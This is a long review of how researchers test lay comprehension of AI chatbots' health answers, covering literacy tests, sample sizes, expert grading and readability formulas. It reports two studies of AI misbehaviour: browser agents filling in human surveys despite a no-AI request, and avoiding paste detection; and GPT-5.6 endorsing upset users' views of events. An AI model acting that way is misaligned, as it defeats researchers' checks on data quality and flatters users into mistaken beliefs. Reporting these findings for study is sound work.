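A score on any of these tests depends on who took it, so researchers often measure participants' health literacy as well. Some of the common instruments test a skill, while others ask people to rate themselves.

| Instrument | What the person does | Type | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| REALM (Rapid Estimate of Adult Literacy in Medicine) | Reads 66 health-related words aloud | Skill | One point per correct pronunciation; 0–44 is low |
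| TOFHLA (Test of Functional Health Literacy in Adults) | Answers 17 number questions about items such as prescription labels and appointment slips, then fills 50 blanks, choosing each word from four | Skill | 0–59 is low, 60–74 marginal, 75–100 adequate |
| Newest Vital Sign | Answers six questions about a nutrition label | Skill | 0–1 means literacy is likely limited, 2–3 possibly limited, 4–6 adequate |
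| HLS-EU questionnaires (47 items, with shorter versions of 12 and 6) | Rates how easy or difficult health tasks seem | Self-report | On the six-item version, an average of up to 2 is inadequate, above 2 and up to 3 problematic, above 3 sufficient |

The scoring of the three skill tests comes from *Low health literacy predicts decline in physical function among older adults*. The tests measure different things. REALM, which the prescription-label study used, tests whether people can recognize and pronounce medical words but not whether they understand them, according to *Chinese health literacy scale for tuberculosis patients*. In TOFHLA's reading section, people fill in missing words by choosing from a set of options. Scores on the Newest Vital Sign, which relies heavily on arithmetic, correlate at about 0.6 with TOFHLA and 0.47 with REALM, according to *Measuring Nutrition and Food Literacy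 in Adults*. Two studies of "low-literacy" readers may therefore be describing rather different people.

The HLS-EU questionnaires came from a European survey and belong to a tradition of subjective assessment, according to *Health literacy in Europe*. One item, recorded in *Study of the psychometric properties of the HLS-EU-12 questionnaire in rural Bangladesh*, asks people how easy it is to "understand the leaflets that come with your medicine", but they are not given a leaflet to read. Such ratings can mislead because people may deceive themselves about their abilities, according to *Effects of Objective and Subjective Health Literacy on Patients' Accurate Judgment*. In an online survey reported in *Characteristics of personal health information management groups*, the group that rated its own general literacy highest scored lowest on a health literacy test. That analysis covered only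 152 people, and careless respondents could produce the same pattern.

Self-ratings can still predict comprehension in some groups. In *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, Bert, Rosset and colleagues (2026) gave the six-item version to Italian adults before testing them on a hospital letter. Adults who rated their health literacy as sufficient understood more of the letter, even after the researchers adjusted for education and a background in healthcare. Among medical and nursing students, the ratings did not predict comprehension. A study of AI answers would do better to use a skill test when it can. The Newest Vital Sign is easier to adapt for a screen than REALM, which needs someone to listen.

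### A worked test

Suppose a person asks about a sore knee and a chatbot gives this answer, invented for the example:

> You can take one 200 mg ibuprofen tablet every four to six hours, or two if one does not help. Do not take more than six tablets in 24 hours. Do not combine ibuprofen with naproxen or other anti-inflammatory painkillers. If you have kidney disease, talk to your doctor before taking it. Stop taking it and get medical help if your stools turn black.

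The tester first lists the facts that would change what a person does, as testers of package leaflets do, and then writes a question about each.

| Fact | Question | Correct option | Wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between doses | You took two tablets at 8 a.m. When is the earliest you can take more? | Noon | 9 a.m.; 10 a.m.; 8 p.m. |
| Daily limit | You took two tablets at 8 a.m., two at noon and two at 4 p.m. How many more can you take before 8 a.m. tomorrow? | None | One; two; four |
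| Other painkillers | Which of these should you not take with ibuprofen? | Naproxen | Acetaminophen; an antacid; vitamin D |
| Kidney disease | A neighbor with a sore knee has been told that her kidneys are not working well. What should she do first? | Talk to her doctor | Take one tablet; take half a tablet; take it with extra water |
| Warning sign | On the third day, your stools turn black. What should you do? | Stop and get medical help | Take it with food; halve the dose; wait two days |

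Most of these questions present a situation, so they test more than the wording. The daily-limit question also requires some addition. To separate arithmetic from reading, a tester could add a question that asks only for the limit.

The tester then randomly assigns people to two groups. One group reads the AI's answer, the other does not, and both take the test. The second group's scores show how much people already knew and which questions they can solve by common sense. For example, many people would probably choose medical help for black stools without reading anything. A question that nearly everyone gets right unaided cannot show that the AI's answer taught them much.

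Guessing inflates both groups' scores. Suppose a share *c* of people know the correct option and everyone else picks at random from *k* options. The share who answer correctly, *p*, is then *c* + (1 − *c*)/*k*. Solving for *c* gives the standard correction:

*c* = (*p* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

With four options per question, correcting for guessing turns a score of 70% into (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 60%. If the group that didn't see the AI answer scored 45%, its corrected score is 27%. The AI answer then raised the share of people who know the facts by 33 percentage points, though the raw scores differ by only 25.

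The correction assumes that people who don't know the answer guess blindly, which is rarely quite true. If they can rule out one of four options, they are guessing among three, and a raw score of 70% should be corrected to 55%. If a common misconception instead draws most of them to one wrong option, they score below chance, and the corrected score understates what the group knows. A corrected score below zero is a sign that many people share the same mistaken belief.

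### How many people a test needs

The gap between reading an answer and reading nothing should be large. The gap between two versions of an answer may be only a few points, and small gaps need large samples. To compare two groups whose expected scores are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of people needed in each is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

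The value 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (80% power). If each person gives one response, the study needs about 1,970 people per group to detect a rise from 70% to 74%, and about 290 per group to detect a rise from 70% to 80%.

Asking each person several questions reduces the number of people needed, but not proportionally, because someone who gets one question right is more likely to get the others right too. With *m* questions per person and a correlation of *ρ* between a person's responses, the tester multiplies *n* by [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*] / *m*. Five questions with a correlation of 0.2 reduce 1,970 people to about 710. The test would still cover only one answer about one drug, and a claim about a chatbot would need many answers on many subjects.

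Bert and colleagues planned for a larger effect, a 10% difference on a five-point test, or half a point. They assumed that scores would have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Detecting the difference would then take about 140 people per group, and they aimed for 150. A study of that size would probably miss the four-point rise.

### Design choices that change the result

A test that leaves the text on the screen measures whether people can find and use information, while one that removes the text also measures memory. The Newest Vital Sign lets people consult the nutrition label because people don't normally memorize labels. A chatbot's answer usually stays on the phone too, so leaving it visible is realistic for a question about the next dose. It is less realistic for the warning about black stools, which helps only if the person remembers it days later or thinks to look again.

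A benefit can disappear if comprehension is tested later. In a study of diabetes education that Talevski and colleagues reviewed, some patients had teach-back after a video and others only watched it. Immediately afterward, the teach-back group remembered more, but two weeks later it did not. A different diabetes trial, with three teaching sessions, still found a benefit after six weeks. Eleven of the 20 studies in the review measured outcomes only right after the teaching. For an AI answer, it makes sense to wait as long as people usually do before acting on it, then test comprehension.

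The choice of questions matters as much as the timing. Chan and colleagues had GPT-4o write ten questions for each summary, and three medical annotators then chose four. All three annotators worked on ten of the summaries, and their agreement was 41%, measured as the number of questions two annotators both chose divided by the number at least one of them chose. Two people picking four of the ten questions at random would average 27%. The annotators discussed their differences and then divided up the other 109 summaries, so for most of the tests, one person judged which questions mattered.

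Questions written from an answer cannot reveal what the answer left out. If a chatbot omits a warning about kidneys, a question writer who works only from its text will not ask about them, and its readers may score higher than readers of a more complete answer. Testers can avoid this by choosing the facts before seeing any answer and using the same questions for every version. Readers then lose points for facts their answer omitted, so the score combines comprehension with completeness. Testers can report the two separately by noting which facts each answer contains.

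Comprehension tests also miss the people who never take them. Chan and colleagues recruited 397 people through Prolific, the website that the Oxford team used. After excluding people with medical training and those who did not complete a first survey, they had 128. Of these, 83 finished the first stage and 50 finished all three. All 50 answered a question about health numbers correctly, and the researchers acknowledge that the group may be more health-literate than the public. People who read with difficulty, speak another language or rarely go online are unlikely to join such a panel, and they may be the ones who don't understand the answers.

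Dropouts can also undermine a comparison. In the Italian study of adults recruited through social media, 25.9% of participants did not complete the comprehension test. Among those who did, readers of a letter rewritten by GPT-4 scored 1.52 points higher out of five than readers of the original. Bert and colleagues calculated how much the missing scores could have changed that difference. It would have been −0.17 if every missing reader of the AI letter had scored 0 and every missing reader of the original had scored 5, and 2.42 if the reverse were true. The first case is very unlikely, and similar shares were missing from both groups, so the advantage is probably real. But its size is less certain than the result for finishers suggests.

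### When participants use chatbots

Some online participants have a chatbot answer for them. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 US participants about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, recruiting from Prolific and from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, another marketplace for small paid tasks. They recorded copying and pasting, and suspected chatbot use when someone copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted an answer into every open-ended question, or admitted using AI. They had disabled pasting for one group. Of the other 199 participants, 46 met at least one of these criteria.

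The survey included a multiple-choice comprehension check after an explanatory paragraph. Suspected chatbot users passed it 67.4% of the time, compared with 90.9% for everyone else. This is surprising, because ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered the question correctly when the researchers tested them. Xu and Malkin suggest that some participants used a chatbot for the written questions and clicked through the others without reading. The platform may also explain part of the gap. By the study's percentages, 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk. The method flagged 83.7% of participants there as suspected chatbot users, compared with 8% in the same survey on Prolific. The study had no independent proof of who had used a chatbot.

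Participants who paste the questions into a chatbot make an AI answer look clearer than it is, while those who click at random make it look less clear. Random assignment spreads these participants across the groups, but they still make a real difference between groups harder to detect. If 8% of participants respond without reading, a true difference of four points shrinks to about 3.7, and the study needs roughly 2,330 people per group to detect it instead of 1,970.

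Written tests are more vulnerable than multiple-choice tests to participants who answer with a chatbot. On an open question about how drone operators should handle data, suspected chatbot replies had a median of 31 words and four themes, compared with 12 words and one theme for other replies. A scorer counting idea units in a free-recall test would give the chatbot's reply a higher mark. Screening out fast responses would not help, because suspected chatbot users took longer on average than other participants.

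The obvious countermeasures have mixed results. When Xu and Malkin disabled pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29.4% of responses were low quality, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. After Prolific participants were asked not to use AI, suspected use fell from 8% to zero, but with 50 people per group that could easily be chance. The researchers recommend making the request anyway, asking again at the end and recording paste events. A comprehension study should also not exclude people for failing questions about the text, because that removes the readers who did not understand it. A separate attention check, such as an instruction to pick a particular option, is safer, though a chatbot can pass many of those.

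AI agents that operate a web browser may make paste records less useful. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin asked three of these agents to fill in the survey. Google's Gemini refused every time, and Anthropic's Claude refused whenever the survey included a request to answer without AI. Perplexity's agent completed 7 of 30 surveys with that request. Claude typed its answers, which left no paste events, and it completed 18 of 30 surveys in which pasting was disabled. Testing people in person avoids most of these problems and can reach readers whom online panels miss, but recruiting 1,970 people per group that way would be slow and expensive.

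## Can experts judge what a lay reader will understand?

In many studies of AI answers, researchers ask professionals to rate how clear an answer is to the public. They assume that experts can predict how readers would score on a comprehension test. If experts could do this, researchers would rarely need to recruit hundreds of people to take the test.

Vajjala and Lučić (2019), in *On Understanding the Relation between Expert Annotations of Text Readability*, compared the reading levels experts gave to texts with how well readers understood them. They used 15 newspaper articles that English teachers had rewritten for elementary, intermediate and advanced learners. The readers were 112 students at an American university who were not native speakers of English. Each student read six articles, two at each level, and answered six questions on each. Some questions required students to find facts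 stated in the text, some to combine facts from different places, and some to make an inference. The same answers were correct for all three versions of an article.

The teachers' levels made no detectable difference to comprehension. Students averaged 4.26 out of 6, and the three levels were almost equally difficult when the researchers estimated difficulty from the students' answers. Text level and the student's score on an English test together explained 5.3% of the variation in comprehension, and only the English score had a measurable effect. The kind of question mattered more, since inference questions were harder than factual ones at every level.

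The rewriting was fairly light, which may explain part of this result. One advanced text began "Amsterdam still looks liberal to tourists", and the elementary version began "To tourists, Amsterdam still seems very liberal." The students were also a poor match for the easiest texts, since none scored below 52 out of 100 on the English test. The teachers' labels did not predict how these readers would do, though teachers may well be able to write for beginners. An expert who grades a chatbot's answer usually knows even less about who will read it.

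### What readers take "common" to mean

It is easier to check whether readers understand the risk of a medicine's side effects, because the correct answer is a number. In 1998 the European Commission recommended five terms for describing how often side effects occur in medicine leaflets, each with a fixed range. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) pooled ten randomized trials in which some people read one of these terms, others read a number, and everyone then estimated the chance of the side effect.

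| Term | Official meaning | How much higher the average estimate was with the term than with a number |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | 10% or more | 32 percentage points |
| Common | 1% to just under 10% | 35 percentage points |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to just under 1% | 11 percentage points |
| Rare | 0.01% to just under 0.1% | 10 percentage points |
| Very rare | Under 0.01% | No pooled figure |

Berry, Knapp and Raynor (2003), in *Communicating risk of medication side effects*, ran some of the early experiments. Webster, Weinman and Rubin (2017), in *People's Understanding of Verbal Risk Descriptors in Patient Information Leaflets*, report that only 7 of 180 people gave estimates for "common" and "rare" that fell within the official ranges. They then asked 1,003 adults in England how many people out of 10,000 would get a side effect described by each term. For mild side effects such as nausea,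 81.2% took "common" to mean more than 1,000 people, which is above the official range, and 84.4% gave an estimate that high for "very common". People seemed to sort all the terms into "likely" and "not likely". Estimates were lower for severe side effects such as seizures, but most people still put "common" above 1 in 10.

Suppose 3% of people who take a new medicine feel sick, and a chatbot tells someone that nausea is a "common" side effect. An expert grader finds the same word in the official product information and marks the answer correct. The reader may take the risk to be one in three and decide not to take the medicine. One in three is a realistic guess. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, describe a trial with 120 patients taking statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol. Those who read that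 a side effect was "common" put its chance at 34.2% on average. Those who read the number, 2.5%, also overestimated the chance, but their average was 8.1%. If the chatbot's users read "common" as Webster's participants did, about four in five would overestimate the 3% risk by a factor of three or more.

Asking people for a percentage may make them invent one they would not otherwise have thought of. But the wording also affected whether they said they would take the medicine. In the trials that Büchter and colleagues pooled, people who read "common" were less willing to take it than people who read a number, by 0.9 points on a six-point scale. Most of them were only imagining that they had been prescribed the medicine, so the effect on real patients is less certain.

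Berry, Holden and Bersellini (2004), in *Interpretation of recommended risk terms*, found that doctors, like lay people, overestimated the risks when they read the official terms. Both groups also overestimated the risks with a second set of recommended terms, though doctors did so by less. A doctor grading the chatbot's sentence about nausea is unlikely to notice a problem, because the word matches the official source. Graders also cannot assume that educated readers will understand the terms, since graduates in Webster's survey were more likely than people without academic qualifications to overestimate the risk described as "common".

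An expert who knows this research could reject an answer that gives only the word. Adding the number may not be enough. Yang and colleagues report a trial with 339 people in which estimates were higher when the word appeared beside the number than when the number appeared alone. A better criterion would require the number alone. Experts can apply this criterion without recruiting readers, but they know to use it only because other researchers tested readers first.

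### Answers that experts rated perfect

Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, compared experts' grades of AI answers with the views of people who might need the advice. Technology-facilitated abuse means using phones, trackers, shared accounts and other technology to spy on, harass or control a partner. The researchers collected real questions about it and put them to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and two chatbots designed for survivors of partner abuse, Ruth and Aimee. Two of the researchers checked 268 answers against trusted sources and scored them for accuracy, completeness and safety. They found 86% lacking in at least one of the three.

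The researchers thought only survivors of such abuse could judge whether a survivor could act on the advice, so they recruited 114 survivors instead of scoring this themselves. Each survivor read five answers and rated how confident they would be in following the advice and how difficult it would be.

Survivors rated the answers that experts considered perfect no easier to act on than the others. Only 22 answers were perfect, and survivors often disagreed about the same answer, so the study could have missed a real difference. The ratings for one chatbot, Aimee, also suggest that the two groups were judging different things. Experts rated 74% of its answers unsafe, the highest share of the four chatbots, while survivors gave it the best average ratings for confidence and difficulty, though its lead over GPT-4o and Claude was small enough to be chance.

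The survivors' comments explain some of the mismatch. GPT-4o advised one person in an abusive relationship to get a separate phone plan. A participant whose spouse paid the bills replied that this "could lead to an argument as to WHY I want to do it". Participants mentioned fear of making the abuse worse 72 times. Another 71 comments described answers as overwhelming, and 41 of these were about Ruth, which begins every answer with the same standard text and gave one answer that was 692 words long.

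The complaints about length conflict with the experts' standard of completeness. The experts noted, for example, that 49 answers did not mention that spyware can survive a factory reset, which erases a phone's data. Adding every missing point would raise a chatbot's score for completeness but make its answers even longer. Ratings of how easy advice would be to follow do not test comprehension, so the study does not show which answers survivors understood best.

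### How rubrics and checklists score communication

Medical rubrics often include communication, but the term can mean several things. In *WHBench*, the women's health test, the three "Communication Quality" criteria cover whether an answer expresses the right degree of certainty, handles changing evidence properly and avoids contradicting itself. An answer full of unexplained medical terms could meet all three. The category is worth 9 of the 92 points available, and language models do the scoring. Two of these models agreed much less on communication (0.285) than on whether the answer followed instructions (0.641), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

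The general criteria that recur across Zheng and colleagues' Chinese cases include communication, disclaimers and safety rules. Chatbots met 60.2% of these criteria but only 38.8% of those about the medical content of a particular case. Every criterion counts equally, so a chatbot can get the same credit for a standard disclaimer as for the right warning about a drug.

The Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool, or PEMAT, deals with clarity more directly. It comes from AHRQ, the US agency that also publishes the teach-back guide. The version for printed material has 17 items on understandability and 7 on actionability, which means whether readers can tell what to do. One item asks whether the material uses common, everyday language, and another asks whether it breaks actions into explicit steps. The rater agrees or disagrees with each item, or marks it as not applicable. The two scores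 are separate, and each is a percentage:

score = 100 × (items the rater agrees with) / (items that apply)

An answer that meets 12 of the 15 understandability items that apply to it scores 80%. AHRQ designed the tool for professionals, such as clinicians and health librarians, who choose material for patients. A rater can use it to catch jargon, long unbroken text and vague instructions. But "nausea is a common side effect" would pass the item on everyday language, because "common" is an everyday word even though it misleads readers.

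Shoemaker, Wolf and Brach (2014), in *Development of the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT)*, compared the tool's scores for materials with the test results of 47 members of the public who used them. People scored 76% on comprehension after using the more actionable materials and 63% after using the less actionable ones. Actionability scores also correlated with the readers' results. Understandability scores did not, though a study of 47 people could easily have missed a modest correlation. Still, a high understandability score is weak evidence that a chatbot's users will understand its answer.

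### Clinicians who rate on patients' behalf

Many studies rely on experts to judge whether answers are understandable, without using a checklist or testing readers. In *The Quality of AI-Generated CABG Counseling*, Özbakkaloğlu, Rahman and colleagues (2026) put 40 patient questions about heart bypass surgery to ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Four heart surgeons from one institution, but no patients, read the answers and rated them from 1 to 5 for accuracy, comprehensibility and unnecessary detail. A 5 for comprehensibility meant the answer was fluent, logical and easy for its intended audience to understand. Half of ChatGPT's answers averaged at least 4.38 for comprehensibility, and half of DeepSeek's averaged at least 4.25.

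The surgeons' scores also depended heavily on who gave them. Agreement between individual surgeons was about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, partly because nearly all the scores were high, which left few differences for raters to agree about. Scores bunched near the top also do little to identify the answers that patients would struggle with.

Specialists can notice some barriers to understanding. Cohen, Tailor and colleagues (2026), in *Ability of Large Language Models to Answer Patients' Questions*, asked eye surgeons to review leaflets that three chatbots had written about rare diseases of the retina. The surgeons complained that the leaflets did not properly explain terms such as "anti-VEGF", a type of drug, and "cryotherapy", a treatment that uses extreme cold. They complained much less about jargon after the researchers asked the chatbots to write for a seventh-grade reader. The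 surgeons picked ChatGPT's leaflet 82% of the time when choosing which one they would give to patients. This is useful evidence of what doctors would hand out, but the study did not test whether patients would learn more from ChatGPT's leaflets.

*Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak et al., 2023) used 195 questions from a Reddit forum where doctors answer the public. Three health professionals compared each doctor's reply with one from ChatGPT, and preferred ChatGPT's in 78.6% of the 585 comparisons. ChatGPT's replies averaged 211 words and the doctors' 52. The people who had asked the questions did not judge the replies, so the study cannot show whether they would have understood ChatGPT's longer replies better.

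### What lay readers miss

Experts also see things that lay readers do not. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) examined whether OpenAI's GPT-5.6 endorsed the writer's view of events when it replied to Reddit posts from people who were upset or wanted advice. If someone writes that a friend canceled dinner out of spite, a chatbot can comfort them without agreeing about the friend's motive. Agreeing may feel supportive, but it may also reinforce a mistaken belief.

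Two raters with clinical training and 94 lay adults used the same list of behaviors to look for signs that a chatbot was endorsing people's views. Both trained raters found endorsement in 30 instances, and a majority of the lay raters caught 18 of these (60%). The lay raters also found the chatbot about equally helpful whether it was told to reply as a friend or as a therapist, although it endorsed people's views more often when replying as a friend.

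The trained raters were an imperfect standard, because their agreement with each other was only 0.40 on endorsement, compared with 0.80 on whether a reply was comforting. The 30 instances include only those on which both raters agreed. Endorsement can also be appropriate, for example when someone really has been treated unfairly, and Chi and colleagues did not measure whether endorsement harmed anyone.

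The case for using experts is stronger when the task is to find factual errors. In the abuse study, the experts found 21 answers that recommended a virtual private network (VPN) against spyware, hijacked accounts or online harassment. A VPN hides a device's internet address but does not remove spyware already on the phone. A survivor could get full marks on a comprehension test based only on the chatbot's answer, follow its advice and still be under surveillance.

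### What an expert grade can certify

Experts can confirm that an answer agrees with the best available sources, includes the facts that matter and contains no danger they recognize. They can also check that it avoids wording that has misled people in earlier tests. Comprehension tests need experts too, to choose which facts to test and to judge readers' replies.

Lay readers may draw the wrong conclusion from an answer that an expert graded highly. To measure how well experts predict comprehension, researchers could ask them to estimate how many lay readers will answer each comprehension question correctly, then give readers the questions and compare the results. Experts might be good at spotting unexplained terms but often miss familiar words that readers misunderstand.

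Professionals can misjudge what the public will understand even when they aim for clarity, as medicine leaflets show. Yang and colleagues describe a test of the European Commission's own leaflet design on 15 key points, where a point succeeded if at least 16 of 20 members of the public got it right. The official design succeeded on 3 points and a version based on information design principles succeeded on 8, so even specialists in presenting information fell short on almost half.

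## Can a readability formula stand in for a reader?

Readability formulas are the easiest substitute for a comprehension test, because a program can apply them almost instantly, without an expert or a reader. The people who devised the best-known formulas tested readers, so some evidence supports the formulas, but it is less clear how far that evidence applies to a chatbot's answer.

### What the formulas were fitted to

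The Flesch-Kincaid grade combines the average length of sentences with the average length of words:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

The formula comes from *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, a 1975 report for the US Navy by Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues. They gave 531 enlisted trainees a standard reading test, then cloze tests on 18 passages from Navy training manuals. Each passage's grade was the reading level at which half the trainees restored at least 35% of the missing words. They then chose the numbers in the formula so that its results came as close as possible to those grades.

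SMOG, the Simple Measure of Gobbledygook, ignores short words altogether. The psychologist Harry McLaughlin published it in 1969, and in its rounded form it is

grade = 3 + √(words of three or more syllables × 30 / sentences)

McLaughlin fitted SMOG to the McCall-Crabbs lessons, a set of graded reading lessons for schoolchildren, using the grade of readers who answered every question on a passage correctly. A SMOG score of "sixth grade" therefore predicts full comprehension by sixth-grade readers, while the same score on Flesch-Kincaid predicts that half of them will fill in about a third of the blanks.

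People who advise writing patient material at about a sixth-grade level usually cite the American Medical Association, whose 2007 manual for clinicians recommended fifth to sixth grade. The common reasoning is that the average US adult reads at about an eighth-grade level, so text a couple of grades lower will suit more people. The target is a rule of thumb, not a level at which tests showed that patients begin to understand.

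### Six short texts

The instruction "Take one pill on an empty stomach. Do not take it with milk." has 13 words, 15 syllables and 2 sentences. Its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 0.39 × 6.5 + 11.8 × 1.154 − 15.59, or about 0.6. The table compares it with five other texts, all invented for this comparison.

| Text | Flesch-Kincaid grade |
|---|---|
| Take one pill on an empty stomach. Do not take it with milk. | 0.6 |
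| Stomach an on pill empty take one. Milk with take not it do. | 0.6 |
| Take one pill on an empty stomach and do not take it with milk. | 3.4 |
| Take one pill on an empty stomach. Do not take it with ibuprofen. | 3.3 |
| Take one pill at night and in the morning if you have pain. Do not take more than two. | 0.5 |
| Take one pill each night. If you are in pain in the morning, take a second pill. Do not take more than two pills in one day. | 0.6 |

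Shuffling the words within each sentence leaves the score unchanged, because the formula doesn't depend on word order. Joining the sentences with "and" adds almost three grades, and so does replacing "milk" with "ibuprofen", though many people with a sore knee have ibuprofen at home. That one replacement raises the SMOG grade even more, from 3 to 6.9. McLaughlin designed SMOG for samples of 30 sentences, and many chatbot answers are much shorter.

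The fifth text has the best score but is easy to misread. Someone without pain might take a pill every night or take none, depending on whether they read "if you have pain" as applying to the night as well as the morning. "More than two" could mean two at once or two a day. The sixth text removes both ambiguities and scores slightly worse.

### What audits of chatbot answers find

Many researchers have applied readability formulas to chatbots' health answers. In *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and Doubao responses to patient questions*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) put 20 questions about pulmonary contusion (a bruised lung) to the three chatbots in August 2026. The median Flesch-Kincaid grade was 16.9 for ChatGPT (running GPT-5.6), 14.0 for ByteDance's Doubao and 13.8 for DeepSeek. A text averaging 23 words per sentence and two syllables per word would score about 17. Xu and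 colleagues cite similar results for answers about breastfeeding and depression around childbirth.

ChatGPT's answers had a median score of 14.9 on SMOG and 18.3 on the Automated Readability Index, which counts characters instead of syllables. The formulas give different scores but mostly rank texts the same way, so reporting several adds little evidence. In this audit, the association between the Automated Readability Index and Flesch-Kincaid was 0.96, where 1 is perfect.

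The grades were almost unrelated to physicians' ratings of the answers. The association between Flesch-Kincaid and the physicians' overall quality score was only 0.16, too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the formulas rated ChatGPT's answers the hardest to read, yet physicians gave them the highest median understandability score on the PEMAT checklist, 83.5%. One of these two measures must be misleading about ChatGPT's answers, but the audit cannot show which because no patient read the answers.

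The grades may also be inexact, because chatbots often write in bullet points and a program that looks for periods can count a whole list as one long sentence. The researchers also did not ask for plain language, so the results describe default answers. Still, formatting cannot easily explain medians more than twice the sixth-grade target, and it is reasonable to conclude that the sentences were long and the vocabulary technical. The audit does not show how many patients would misunderstand the answers, or which parts they would misunderstand.

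### Do the scores match what readers report?

In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025) compared readability formulas with human ratings of plain-language summaries. They used 60 summaries of ten scientific papers, some summaries written by experts and some by GPT-3, which people had rated from 1 to 5 for reading ease. They reversed the sign of scores where necessary so that a positive correlation always means the formula and the raters agreed.

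| Measure | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|
| Dale-Chall | 0.37 |
| Coleman-Liau | 0.36 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 0.29 |
| Gunning Fog | 0.21 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 0.16 |
| Spache | 0.13 |
| Automated Readability Index | 0.10 |
| Linsear Write | −0.06 |
| Five language models | 0.45 to 0.56 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in ratings that a measure accounts for. That share is under 3% for Flesch-Kincaid, the most common formula in research on plain-language summaries, and about 14% for Dale-Chall, which checks words against a list of familiar ones. With only 60 summaries, the true correlation for Flesch-Kincaid could be between about −0.10 and 0.40, so the formulas' ranking in the table is uncertain. The safer conclusion is that none of them correlated strongly with the ratings.

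The formulas rated some clear texts as difficult and some difficult texts as easy. Raters gave one summary about a breath test for lung damage 4.05 out of 5, but its Flesch-Kincaid grade was 13.9. The summary explained "acute respiratory distress syndrome" as "a very serious lung disease", but the formula counts the term's syllables and does not account for the explanation. A medical abstract full of acronyms such as GCDC, HPLC and SPE had a grade of only 10.0, partly because acronyms count as short words. Cachola and colleagues also scored ten collections of science writing. By Flesch-Kincaid, computer-science abstracts written for experts ranked second most readable, after summaries written for children.

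The people who rated the summaries did not have to show what they had learned, so their ratings measure perceived understanding. A formula could in principle predict comprehension better than it predicts ratings, but the prescription labels described earlier are evidence against this, because patients understood the versions with higher grade levels much better. In a crowdsourced study described in the next section, formulas also gave better scores to the summaries that readers understood less well.

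### Do the scores match how people read?

Eye movements provide evidence of reading difficulty that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the text. When reading is hard, people look at words for longer, skip fewer of them and go back more often. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Measures* (Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues, 2025) used these signs to test readability formulas, commercial scoring systems and language models. The version accepted for publication in 2026 covers 638 adults, including native and non-native speakers of English.

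The participants read 30 news articles, in 162 paragraphs, from the same kind of teaching material that Vajjala and Lučić used. Each paragraph had an original and a simplified version, and different people read each version. For every pair, the researchers calculated how much easier the simplified version was to read and how much each formula's score improved. If a formula works, the pairs whose scores improved most should also show the largest improvement in reading. Comparing two versions of the same paragraph keeps the topic constant, which matters because most formulas looked better when the researchers compared texts on different topics.

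Most of the correlations were low, and many were indistinguishable from zero. Two commercial systems used in education, Lexile and TextEvaluator, did especially poorly, and newer methods were no better than older ones. Dale-Chall and Coleman-Liau were the strongest of the traditional formulas, as they were in the comparison with ratings. Gruteke Klein and colleagues attribute this to the two formulas' close link with word length, which predicted reading about as well on its own.

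The best predictor overall was surprisal, a measure of how unexpected each word is after the words before it:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word, given the preceding words)

A language model supplies the probability. A word with a one in two chance of coming next has a surprisal of 1, and a word with a one in 16 chance has a surprisal of 4. Average surprisal would almost certainly rise if someone shuffled the pill instructions, so it detects a problem that Flesch-Kincaid misses. It would probably not detect the ambiguous instruction about pain, which reads smoothly.

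Text can also become easier to read without being better understood. In an earlier analysis of 360 of these readers, simplification cut the time spent on each word by about 12 milliseconds, but comprehension hardly changed. A formula that fails to predict eye movements might still predict comprehension. The texts were news articles for adults, so the results may not hold for medical advice or for people who struggle to read.

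Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of evidence to AI text in *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*. They trained a model on eye-tracking records to estimate how long people spend on each word, had GPT-5.6 rewrite 496 news articles, and used the model to estimate reading times for both versions. The rewrites took an estimated 1.57% longer per word but 1.19% less time in total, because they were shorter.

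These differences are small compared with the model's errors. On articles it had not seen, its estimates were off by about 15 milliseconds per word, while the gap between human and AI text was 3.5 milliseconds. Averaging over 496 pairs can reveal a gap smaller than the typical error, but only if the errors are similar for both kinds of text. The researchers could not check this because they had no eye-tracking records for AI-written text.

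Cekini and colleagues also correlated changes in wording with changes in estimated reading time per word. The correlation was 0.588 for word length, 0.438 for surprisal and −0.405 for word frequency. Because a model estimated the reading times, these correlations partly reflect what the model learned to respond to.

In the study's rewrites, the average word grew from 4.95 to 5.25 characters. The Automated Readability Index adds 4.71 grades for each extra character per word, so this change alone would raise a text's score by about 1.4 grades. The estimated increase in reading time was under 2% per word. A gap of about one grade between two answers may therefore make very little difference to the people reading them.

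### Language models as readability judges

A language model can take account of word order, definitions and assumed knowledge, which formulas ignore. In an early test, *Measuring and Modifying the Readability of English Texts with GPT-4*, Trott and Rivière (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo to rate 4,724 short excerpts that teachers had already compared in pairs for readability. Its ratings correlated with the teachers' scores at 0.76, while scores from two random halves of the teachers' data correlated with each other at 0.63. Three properties of the words (how common they are, how concrete they are and the age at which people learn them) explained about 36% of the variation in the teachers' scores, compared with 58% for GPT-4 Turbo's ratings.

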